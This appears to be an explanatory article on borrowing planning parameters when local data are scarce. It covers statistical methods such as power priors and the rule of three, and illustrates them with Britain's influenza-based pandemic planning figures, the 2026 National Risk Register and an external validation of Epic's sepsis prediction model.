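# Setting planning parameters for AI capability and risk scenarios when local data are scarce

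## Planning parameters and the ways of borrowing them

A planning parameter is a number that planners take as given, such as an attack rate, a failure rate, a doubling time or a cost per event. Planners often need these numbers before anyone has observed the thing they are planning for. For example, an insurance office will start using an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) on 1,000 claims a week next month. The office has to hire clerks now to correct the claims the agent gets wrong, but nobody there has run the agent yet. The clerks would have to correct 20 claims a week if the failure rate were 2%, and 100 if it were 10%.

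The office has no local data, meaning no observations of the specific system, place and conditions the plan is for. It has a report from another insurer, which ran a similar agent on 400 claims and counted 8 failures. That insurer is the source case, which is the past event, model, field or place from which a planner borrows a parameter. The office is the target case, the situation to which the planner applies the borrowed parameter.

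A planner may want that number as a central estimate, the best single guess at the parameter, or as a bounding value, chosen so that the truth is unlikely to be worse. Two percent could be a fair central estimate for the office but a poor bounding value. Planners can also be cautious about whole scenarios. Britain prepares for national emergencies with reasonable worst-case scenarios, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. Such a scenario fixes many parameters at once, and setting each one cautiously does not ensure that the scenario as a whole is reasonable.

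Planners usually have to borrow parameters for advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of historical data among the main reasons AI risk is so uncertain. There is also no agreed method for modelling that risk. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

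Medicine has far more practice at this. Drug developers can enrol only a few children in a trial, so they borrow from trials in adults. The FDA, the US drug regulator, covers such borrowing in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) counted 218 distinct methods in 159 papers, but they excluded any paper that had no primary outcomes from the target population. All 218 methods therefore start with at least a few local results, which the insurance office does not yet have.

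Planners borrow parameters in four ways. They copy the value, scale it, widen its range, or use it as a starting point and correct it with local data.

### Copying, scaling and widening

Copying means writing 2% into the plan unchanged. In the medical literature, the conditions for doing this are strict. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions under which a trial could reuse patients from an earlier one as its comparison group, including the same investigators, similar patients and roughly the same period. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, note that historical data only occasionally meet those conditions exactly. They accept plain pooling of old and new data only where both come from essentially the same study, which they say seldom happens.

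Scaling corrects for a difference that the planner can measure. Suppose the other insurer's agent failed on 1% of simple claims and 5% of complex ones, and three quarters of its claims were simple. That mix gives the 2% in the report. If only 40% of the office's claims are simple, the same two rates give 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%. Analysts reweight crash rates of driverless taxis in the same way to apply them to new cities. Reweighting fails when the source has no data on some of the target's cases. If the other insurer never handled a claim in Spanish, its records can't provide a failure rate for Spanish claims, however they are weighted.

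The planner can also choose what to scale. Where a source study had a control group, Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparison between treated and untreated patients may be more reliable to borrow than the raw outcome of the treated. For the office, that would mean borrowing the ratio of the agent's failure rate to the clerks'. Suppose the other insurer's clerks failed on 4% of claims and the agent on 2%, and the office's clerks fail on 6%. The planner would then estimate that the agent will fail on half of 6%, or 3%, of the office's claims. The ratio accounts for whatever makes claims at this office harder for clerks and the agent alike, but not for anything that makes them harder only for the agent.

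Planners widen a borrowed range to allow for differences they suspect but cannot measure. Suppose the other insurer needed 40 minutes on average to repair a failed claim, with a standard error of 2 minutes. Without widening, the 95% range is 36 to 44 minutes. To account for differences between offices, the standard model that Wang and colleagues describe treats each office's true value as a draw from a common distribution with standard deviation ν. The variance of a value borrowed from a single source is then σ² + 2ν², where σ is the source's standard error. The ν² is counted twice because the source office and the target office can each differ from the average. If ν is 10 minutes, the variance is 4 + 200, the standard deviation is about 14 minutes, and the 95% range is 12 to 68 minutes.

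Almost none of that width comes from the size of the source's sample. If the other insurer had timed a million repairs, the range would still be about 12 to 68. More source cases would narrow it somewhat, to roughly 19 to 61 with ten similar offices instead of one. The planner could also use them to estimate how much offices differ, whereas with one source case the planner has to choose ν by judgement.

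### Letting local data correct the borrowed value

Now suppose the office tries the agent on 20 of its own claims and it fails on 2. The local failure rate is 10%, but the sample is so small that, taken alone, it is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 32%. The borrowed rate of 2% is based on much more evidence, but that evidence comes from somewhere else.

The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, combines the two. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of a parameter before the new data come in. Ibrahim and Chen build it from the source data, but first raise the likelihood of those data to a power a between 0 and 1:

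prior for the target ∝ (likelihood of the source data)^a × initial prior

At a = 1 a source observation counts as much as a local one, and at a = 0 it counts for nothing. With simple counts of success and failure, raising the likelihood to the power a amounts to multiplying the source counts by a. The estimate is then a weighted average, which Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, write in a general form that covers many borrowing methods. For the office it is

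(2 + 8a) / (20 + 400a).

| Weight a | Source runs that count | Estimated failure rate | Bad claims per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 2.4% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.7% | 47 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 100 |

(Strictly, these are the most probable values when the initial prior is uniform. The averages run higher, 6.1% instead of 4.7% at a = 0.1, because with so few data even a uniform prior has some pull.)

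The staffing need in the table varies fourfold even though the data stay the same. The variation comes entirely from the choice of a, which is hard to justify. Kimura and Tamano observe that practitioners mostly tune such weights by simulation, which covers only the differences between source and target that the designer thought to simulate.

A low weight may also fail to limit the source's influence, which depends on a multiplied by the source's sample size. Wang and colleagues warn that a large source can therefore dominate even when it conflicts with the local data. If the other insurer had logged 800 failures in 40,000 runs, the same 2%, then a = 0.1 would give 82 / 4,020, or 2.0%, and the office's own 20 claims would barely affect the estimate.

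Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, a single-author preprint, derives the weight that best predicts the new data:

a* = d / (2ND + d)

Here N is the number of source observations, d is the number of parameters in the model (one, for a failure rate) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the source's distribution is from the target's. If the distributions are identical, D is zero and the planner should pool everything. If they differ at all, the number of observations worth borrowing can never exceed d / 2D, however large the source. If the office's true rate is 10% and the source's is 2%, D is about 0.051 and the 400 runs are worth between 9 and 10 observations. If the office's true rate is 4%, they are worth about 66. Reznik calculates that giving full weight to a large, badly matched source is far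 worse than using no source at all.

The obvious trouble is that D depends on the local failure rate, which is the thing the office wants to know. Reznik replies that the optimum is flat, so that an order-of-magnitude guess at D will do. That holds for the score he uses, average predictive loss. It is less comforting for the office, because the weights for true rates of 10% and 4% lead to estimates of 7.4% and 3.9%, and one needs nearly twice the clerks of the other. (With only 20 local runs the formula is in any case a rough guide.)

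Many methods let the data set the weight, borrowing heavily if source and local results agree and lightly if they clash. The simplest, test-then-pool, pools the two unless they differ significantly, in which case it drops the source. With a true rate of 2%, the chance of 2 or more failures in 20 is about 6%, slightly too high to count as a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. The office would therefore pool everything and plan for 2.4%. One more failure among the 20 would push the chance below 1%, so the office would discard the source and its estimate would jump to 15%. Smoother methods avoid this sudden jump, but they still have to measure agreement from the same 20 claims.

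Kimura and Tamano instead make the assumption explicit by having the user declare how large a mismatch to allow for, because strict error control against every possible mismatch would force the weight to zero. The bias from borrowing is then the source's share of the estimate times the gap between source and target. At a = 0.1 the source supplies two thirds of the evidence, so if the office judges that its true rate is within 5 percentage points of the other insurer's, it can expect a bias of at most about 3.3 points. The 5 points are still a judgement, but a manager can argue about them more easily than about a = 0.1.

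### When nothing has failed yet

Local data often contain no failures. A failure rate of zero is a poor planning parameter, but a record without failures does support an upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Twenty claims without a failure give an upper bound of about 15%, and 300 give about 1%.

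Under the rule, lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, so planners keep borrowing parameters even when tests are easy to run.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 clean runs are 30 repeats each of 10 different claims, and the agent always repeats a correct result on the same claim. Then the office has only 10 independent trials, and the bound is about 26% (3/n is a little crude for small n). The rule also covers only the conditions of the trials, so a clean record on simple claims puts no bound on failures with complex ones.

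### Lookalike distributions

The methods described so far borrow a single rate or average. For losses, planners need a whole distribution, including the rare, extreme losses. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using a "lookalike distribution", taken from a similar process that does not involve AI, until real data arrive.

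Perrier gives two versions. In the first, the planner starts with the non-AI distribution unchanged, re-estimates its parameters as records of the AI system come in, and switches to another family of curves if the fit is poor. In the second, the planner alters the distribution from the outset to allow for failures that the old process never had. The outcome comes from the familiar distribution with probability 1 − ε, and from a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are much more common, with probability ε. In his warehouse example, human pickers take 10 time units on average and robots take 8, but 2% of the time something goes badly wrong with the robots and the delay is drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution.

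The expected loss depends heavily on ε. Suppose a failure of the old process costs $10,000 on average, and the planner adds a 1% chance (ε) that a failure of the AI version costs $5 million. The expected loss per failure becomes 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000, or about $60,000. About $50,000 of that comes from the tail the planner added, and the rest from the well-documented part of the distribution. The expected loss is about $15,000 if ε is 0.1% and about $160,000 if ε is 3%. The typical loss hardly changes across these values, so a planner who used it as the central estimate would miss the tail risk.

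Perrier leaves ε and the heaviness of the tail to expert judgement, and expects data to correct these estimates later. The correction will be slow, because an AI system with a 1% chance of disaster per failure has more than a one-in-three chance of going through 100 failures without a disaster.

His own toy simulation shows how easily such a judgement can go wrong. In the forecasting stage of the warehouse's supply chain, the AI's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, and a separate component, with a 2% chance of occurring, is meant to add extreme ones. But that component has a mean of about 3.7 and about 95% of its values fall below 10, so most of the "extreme" errors are no larger than ordinary ones.

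The overall results also depend on how Perrier links the stages. In one run he uses a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one, including the correlations between them. Replacing all three stages with AI then lowers the average total from 13.0 to 11.8 but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. In another run he uses a Markov chain, in which the process moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. There the same replacement raises the average total from 39.6 to 43.9 and the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 211. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average and fattens the tail, but the average fell only in the copula run. He chose the inputs for illustration, so neither run is evidence about real warehouses.

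If the size of the tail has to be a judgement, it can be obtained through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. In a common form, each specialist gives a low, a high and a best estimate alone, reads the others' reasons, and then revises. Some versions also test the specialists on questions whose answers the organisers know, and give more weight to those whose 90% ranges contained the truth about 90% of the time. Touzet and colleagues recommend elicitation with this sort of calibration over loose impressions. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to AI risk models. Calibration is especially difficult for rare AI disasters because there are hardly any past cases on which to score experts, and someone who is well calibrated on ordinary software faults may still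 be unable to estimate ε.

### Stacked worst cases

A planner who wants to prepare for a bad year but takes a cautious value for each of several uncertain parameters can end up planning for something that should almost never happen. Suppose there are five independent parameters, and the planner sets each at a level that the true value has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding. The chance that all five true values exceed those levels is (1/20)^5, or one in 3.2 million.

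The size of the distortion depends on how the parameters combine. If the plan multiplies five of them (claims, failure rate, minutes per repair and so on) and each one-in-twenty value is double the central estimate, the stacked plan provides for 2^5 = 32 times the central case. But if the five uncertainties are independent and lognormal, the usual shape for quantities that multiply, the product has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding about 4.7 times the central case. The plan is therefore nearly seven times as large as its stated level of caution requires, and the surplus has to come out of some other budget.

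The remedy is to apply caution only once, to the final result. The planner gives every parameter its full range, draws from all the ranges together many thousands of times, and reads the one-in-twenty level off the resulting totals. Some industries still prefer margins on the inputs. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that practice ranged from conservative design margins to best-estimate risk profiles. A margin on one critical component is easy to defend, but multiplying margins on every parameter produces a number that is hard to interpret.

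All of this assumes that the parameters are independent. If they tend to be bad together, that assumption leads planners to underestimate the joint risk rather than overestimate it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a common cause that drives all five parameters to their bad levels at once. Each parameter can still have a 1-in-20 chance of being bad, but the chance that all five are bad is now about 1 in 100, some 32,000 times higher than the independent calculation implies. If the five always move together, the chance is 1 in 20, and the stacked plan is right.

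Common causes are easy to find in AI systems. If the same model reads the claim, sets the payment and checks the result, one blind spot can spoil all three steps. In an attack on a computer network, the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did. Yet Jackson and colleagues point out that simpler risk models often treat such variables as independent or only weakly related, and Touzet and colleagues find the same neglect in published attempts to quantify AI risk. A copula can represent this dependence, but choosing one raises the problem of the tail again. The Gaussian copula, which Perrier uses, lets ordinary values move together but treats the most extreme ones, which concern a worst-case planner, as nearly independent.

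### Questions to put to every case

Before choosing a method, the planner has to compare the source case with the target case. Hatswell and colleagues replaced Pocock's pass-or-fail conditions with questions about how a study measured its outcomes, whom it enrolled and how the disease and treatment worked, to guide the choice of method. The same approach works outside medicine. The planner should scale the source value if the difference is measurable, and widen the range or give the source less weight if the size of the difference is unknown. Some differences require discarding the source.

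- Is it the same outcome? Hatswell and colleagues examined a set of historical patients assembled to judge a colorectal cancer drug, and found that the records covered overall survival only. The drug's trial had response rate as its main outcome, so on that point there was nothing to compare. The other insurer's 8 "failures" might be wrong payments, or they might include every claim that the agent handed back to a clerk.
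- Is it the same mechanism? A rate carries over best when the same thing causes the failures in both places. An agent that fails on blurred scans will do well at an office with clean ones, whatever its record elsewhere.
- Is it the same exposure? This covers the number of chances to fail, the mix of cases and the way someone selected them. A trial that admits only patients who have completed a break from their previous treatment has already lost those who died during the break. An insurer that gives its agent only pre-sorted claims has done something similar.
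- Are the safeguards the same? If a clerk checked every payment at the other insurer, its 2% is the rate of failures that got past both the agent and the clerk. An office that plans to do without the check cannot use that number for the agent alone.
- Is it the same period? In medicine, general care improves, and old control groups come to look worse than untreated patients would today. AI vendors replace their models within months, so a failure rate from last year may describe a product that nobody sells any more.
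- Are the events independent? The question applies to the observations in the source (400 claims, or 20 claims tried 20 times each?) and again to the parameters in the plan, where a single shared fault can turn five separate one-in-twenty risks into one.

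## Influenza figures in Britain's pandemic plan

In 2019 the British government's planning figure for a pandemic was 820,000 deaths. Officials had no data on the next pandemic, so they based the figure on influenza. A coronavirus caused the pandemic that began a few months later. It killed far fewer than 820,000 people in Britain, but the government almost entirely abandoned its pandemic strategy at the start of the outbreak.

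### How officials set a worst case

Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios come from a classified assessment of national risks, and the National Risk Register is its public version. A department or agency owns each risk, gathers the evidence on it and proposes new risks in its field. The 2016 assessment, made public through the Covid-19 inquiry, describes this arrangement (Cabinet Office, 2024). The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated the owners, and the health department owned the pandemic risk and designed its scenarios. *Module 1*, the inquiry's first report, traces the 2014 and 2016 scenarios to February 2013 advice from the department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens (Hallett, 2024).

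A scenario also had to be likely enough to count as reasonable. In 2014 and 2016 officials excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the following five years.

Other experts then challenge the owner's draft. The UK government says in its guide to the 2026 register that panels from industry, local services, charities and universities review the risks alongside government specialists, partly to avoid groupthink. Hallett had found that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received. Nobody outside government reviewed the method as a whole until 2021, when the Royal Academy of Engineering did so at the secretariat's request.

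Each scenario gets two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments rate each kind by its scope, scale and duration. The likelihood score represents one of five probability bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%.

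The probability covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. This makes sense for each kind of risk, but the scores of a flood and a cyberattack are therefore not directly comparable. If each has a steady 2% chance of happening in any year, the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the cyberattack has a 4.0% chance over two years and scores 3.

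### The parts of the 820,000

The death total comes from two borrowed parameters, the share of the population that falls ill and the share of the ill who die. In the 2019 assessment's scenario, half the population (32.8 million people) falls ill and 2.5% of them (820,000) die. The 2016 scenario had 30 million ill and 750,000 dead, also 2.5%. The total rose only because officials used a larger population figure.

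Hallett's summary of past outbreaks shows how unusual a fatality ratio of 2.5% is. These are the respiratory ones, and all the figures are approximate:

| Outbreak | UK deaths | Share of cases who died | Widespread infection without symptoms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Russian flu", 1889–94 | 132,000 | 0.1–0.28% | Unknown |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 228,000 | 2.5–10% | Yes |
| Influenza, 1957–59 | 5,000 | 0.017–0.1% | Yes |
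| Influenza, 1968–70 | 37,500 | 0.1–0.2% | Yes |
| Influenza, 1977–78 | 6,000 | under 0.1% | Yes |
| SARS, 2002–03 | 0 | 9.6% | No |
| Swine flu, 2009–10 | 457 | 0.01–0.02% | Yes |
| MERS, from 2012 | 3 | 34.3% | Not at first |
| Covid-19, to June 2023 | 225,668 | 0.67–1.18% (of all infections) | Yes |

Among the influenza pandemics only 1918 comes anywhere near 2.5%, and 2.5% is the bottom of its range. The other parameter, half the population ill, is harder to trace. If 2.5% of cases died in 1918, then 228,000 deaths imply about 9 million cases, or roughly a fifth of the British population of the time. A higher fatality ratio would imply fewer still. (Far more people caught the virus in the end, but a case fatality ratio leaves out infections that nobody recognised.)

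The planners combined the lethality of 1918 with more than twice its apparent attack rate, the share of people who fall ill. Scaling the deaths of 1918 to the present population gives something like 340,000, so the planners' figure of 820,000 is about 2.4 times the worst pandemic on record. That margin is defensible for a bounding value because the planners had, in effect, combined only two cautious values.

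The likelihood is harder to defend. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any given year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century. In the same sentence they gave him the worst case of 750,000 deaths. The three pandemics were presumably those of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the last two killed 5,000 and 37,500 people in Britain. The 3% is therefore the chance of a pandemic of any size, and the chance of one like 1918, based on the same century, is at most 1% a year. Multiplying the two numbers in the briefing gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, while using 1% gives 7,500.

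### The scenario taken from SARS

The assessments had one other scenario for human disease, called "emerging infectious diseases". In 2014 and 2019 it involved 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. It was based on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and infected 8,096 people worldwide. Britain had four of those cases and no deaths. The planners were thus generous by ordinary standards, allowing for an outbreak 500 times the size of Britain's, with about the same fatality ratio as SARS had worldwide.

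SARS stayed small because few people carried it without symptoms, so health workers could find the infected, trace their contacts and stop the spread. In the 2019 scenario, officials assumed that basic contact tracing would control the next outbreak too. The expert committee had given them little ground for this. It called a new infection of this sort likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department then based the scenario on SARS alone, which Hallett considers a significant error.

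Between 2008 and 2019, successive risk assessments referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked the government for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had drawn up for themselves. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

By 2019, British planners had one scenario in which a disease reached half the population despite any countermeasures, and another in which contact tracing stopped it after a couple of thousand cases. They had no scenario for a disease that could spread as widely as influenza but that a government could slow.

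### Covid-19 against the two figures

Covid-19 was such a disease. The official count of UK deaths had reached 225,668 by June 2023. That is a little over a quarter of the influenza figure and about 1,100 times the figure in the scenario for emerging infections, where a new coronavirus belonged.

The comparison with influenza makes the plan look somewhat better than it was, because the 820,000 deaths were for a pandemic with no countermeasures, while the 225,668 people died despite lockdowns and vaccines. Hallett's table shows that 0.67% to 1.18% of infected people died of Covid-19 and that over 90% of the population eventually caught it. If 90% of 67 million people had caught it at that fatality rate, roughly 400,000 to 710,000 would have died, not counting anyone who died because the hospitals were full. The influenza figure would probably still have been an upper bound on deaths, but by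 a much smaller margin.

The officials went wrong in how they used the number. The 2019 assessment noted that the scenario left out response measures because nobody could predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. That is a sensible way to calculate a bounding value. But the planners then treated the 32.8 million cases as something the country would have to cope with, when they should also have asked how to prevent some of them. Britain entered 2020 without a test, trace and isolate system that it could expand to the scale of a pandemic.

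The cost of stopping people from meeting had also not been assessed. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic planning pointed out that the risk assessments still did not fully cover such measures, even though the lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

Hancock told the inquiry that believing nothing could be done about the spread was a failure of doctrine. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he half agreed. In his view, planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic on that scale, but they also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed.

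In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to respond to emergencies and recover from them, but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated the point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had begun "to sound like a broken record".

### One scenario or several

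Hallett finds five flaws in the old assessments. Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario and its likelihood, and they planned for the effects of a disease without planning to prevent its spread. They also neglected how one emergency can set off others, gave too little thought to people who were already vulnerable, and did not link the assessment to a strategy for acting on it.

For Scotland's version of the risk assessment, Scottish officials took the UK document and replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. This corrected for the size of the population but not for its health, age or poverty, which also affect how many people a virus kills.

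Hallett recommends that the four governments of the UK move away from relying on reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, covering different risks and the different forms each can take. The Royal Academy of Engineering gave much the same advice in 2021. Hallett also wants officials to give likelihood less weight, since a very unlikely event can still be disastrous. Deirdre Hine warned in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu that people tend to read a single scenario as a forecast.

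Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the old approach. She told the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything that could happen. She said the assessment was meant to identify the capabilities the country needed, which responders would then adapt quickly to the actual emergency. Developing several pandemic scenarios would, she said, have taken too many resources, and her secretariat did not realistically have the capacity.

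This approach has considerable merit. A hospital manager with one demanding scenario knows what to prepare for, and a hospital that can cope with its share of 30 million influenza cases can also cope with its share of 3 million. Influenza was also the right disease to put first. Experts throughout the Western world ranked it as the greatest large-scale health emergency, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

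But the argument holds only if other emergencies need less of the same things. Covid-19 needed different things, above all mass testing and tracing, which a scaled-down influenza plan could not provide. The objection about resources is also weaker than it looks, because the planners did not need dozens of scenarios. One more, with a new virus that spreads like influenza but that isolation can slow, would have shown the need for testing and tracing.

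Hallett concludes that SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She therefore rejects the description of Covid-19 by several witnesses and departments as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. Her table also includes a possible precedent, the "Russian flu" of 1889, which may have been caused by a coronavirus. This is easier to see now than it was in 2013, but the expert committee's refusal to estimate the impact of a new infection was a reason at the time to widen the range well beyond 200 deaths.

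### The government's response

The government has changed the scenarios more than the numbers in them. In the 2022 assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic and raised their estimates of the likelihood of both pandemics and emerging infections. The government's later pandemic strategy covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Its *Health security risk assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (2025) develops a separate worst case for each health hazard, which is closer to what Hallett asked for.

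Hallett wanted to abolish the system in which one department leads on each risk. The UK government says in its update on her recommendations that it will keep the system but give the Cabinet Office a stronger role. It argues that departments know their sectors best and that duplicating their work at the centre would blur responsibilities.

Officials removed the name of the disease from the pandemic scenario but kept the fatality ratio and attack rate they had used for influenza. In a post-Covid online version of the register, the Cabinet Office describes an unmitigated pandemic in which 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. In the 2025 register's worst case, half the population fell ill, with 1.34 million hospital admissions and 840,000 deaths. The admissions and deaths are 4% and 2.5% of about 33.5 million people.

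### The register of July 2026

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. Its pandemic scenario concerns "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen nobody has identified yet. Up to half the population still falls ill in it, though according to the guide to the register, the share could be higher or lower depending on the pathogen. The scenario scores 5 for impact, the maximum, and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5% to 25% chance over five years.

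The old estimate of 3% a year comes to about 14% over five years, which would fit in that band. But the score may share the old estimate's ambiguity about whether it refers to the full scenario or to any pandemic. A chance of at least 5% in five years means about once a century or more often. If the score refers to the full scenario, and that scenario still includes some 840,000 deaths, a pandemic more than twice as deadly per head as that of 1918 would have to occur at least that often. Hallett's table lists no such pandemic since 1889. If the score refers to any pandemic, 4 is plausible, but it does not belong beside the maximum impact.

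#### Two newer source cases

The 2026 register also includes scenarios based on recent accidents. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks, including a "digital resilience failure". This scenario draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. The official risk matrix scores it 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports much wider ranges for a digital outage, from a 1% chance to more than 25%, and from moderate to catastrophic harm. These ranges may express the uncertainty around the official scores, and a planner who looks only at the matrix would miss that uncertainty.

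The scenario is also harsher than its source case. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, communications, emergency services, transport, border control, banking and broadcasting shut down, and smartphones and other smart devices fail widely. The 2024 fault affected one company's software on one operating system, and phones kept working. Officials seem to have kept the mechanism, in which many organisations depend on the same product and lose it at once, but assumed a more important product. This avoids the mistake they made with SARS, when they kept the features that had limited the original outbreak. But it also means the 2024 outage is little help in judging how likely the larger failure is.

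The source case for a national power cut is now the blackout of 2025, when a cascading voltage surge cut off electricity across much of Spain and Portugal. The government still rates this risk as catastrophic but of low likelihood. It would be hard to derive a British failure rate from one blackout on a different grid, but the blackout is better evidence about the sequence of events. In the British scenario, everyone without a backup generator loses power instantly and without warning, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications soon fail too. The advice to operators of critical sites is to make sure that their generators work and to check which of their suppliers need constant power. This partly answers Hallett's criticism that officials had assessed emergencies one at a time.

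#### AI as a chronic risk

AI has no likelihood or impact score of its own in the register. The government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events such as a flood or an attack, and chronic ones, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which officials assess using a different method.

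AI can still affect the scores of acute risks. At every update, the owner of each acute risk has to show how the chronic risks interact with it or make it worse. The guide's example is cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. The owner of a cyberattack scenario should therefore raise its likelihood or impact score if better AI models make the attacks easier.

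This is a reasonable way to handle a technology that changes many risks slightly. It works less well if AI worsens several risks at once, because each owner adjusts a single scenario and no owner is responsible for the combination. It also leaves no obvious place for a sudden event that an AI system causes by itself.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say whether it would. He replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihood or impact for them (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When the new register came out in July, the government's guide did not mention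 such a scenario among the additions, so a council or company that wants to plan for one has no official figure to start from.

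## A sepsis alert moved from one hospital to another

British officials could not observe the next pandemic in advance, but a hospital that buys a prediction model can find out within weeks how well it works on its own patients. Hospitals commonly switch such models on without checking. One well-documented case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States.

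Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the staff. Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

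Those three systems are the source case, and a hospital that switches the model on borrows three parameters from it. One is the alert threshold, which Epic recommended setting between 5 and 8. Another is the workload, meaning how many alerts staff will get and how many will be correct. Aquino cites an Epic report in which 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4%, and 50% at a threshold of 40%.

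The last is an accuracy figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which Epic put at 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, it is the same at every alert threshold, and a hospital cannot use it to estimate the number of alerts.

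### The test at Michigan Medicine

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against which patients developed sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64).

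They also counted what happened at a threshold of 6. The paper gives the number of stays, septic patients, alerts and missed cases, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore flagged 33% of the septic patients (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of the others (its specificity). It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. These percentages match those in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

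The workload is heavier if staff reassess a patient every time the score passes 6. They would have to make 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

### Fewer septic patients, more false alarms

The share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model works equally well everywhere:

share correct = (sensitivity × sepsis rate) / (sensitivity × sepsis rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − sepsis rate))

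Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 7% develop sepsis. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, the model flags 23 of the 70 septic patients and 158 of the other 930, so about 13% of its alerts are correct. If only 2% of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model flags about 7 of the 20 septic patients and 167 of the other 980, and about 4% of its alerts are correct.

The second hospital handles nearly as many alerts as the first, 173 compared with 181, but finds less than a third as many cases. A manager there who borrowed only the first hospital's alert rate would staff the ward correctly but greatly overestimate how many cases the staff would find.

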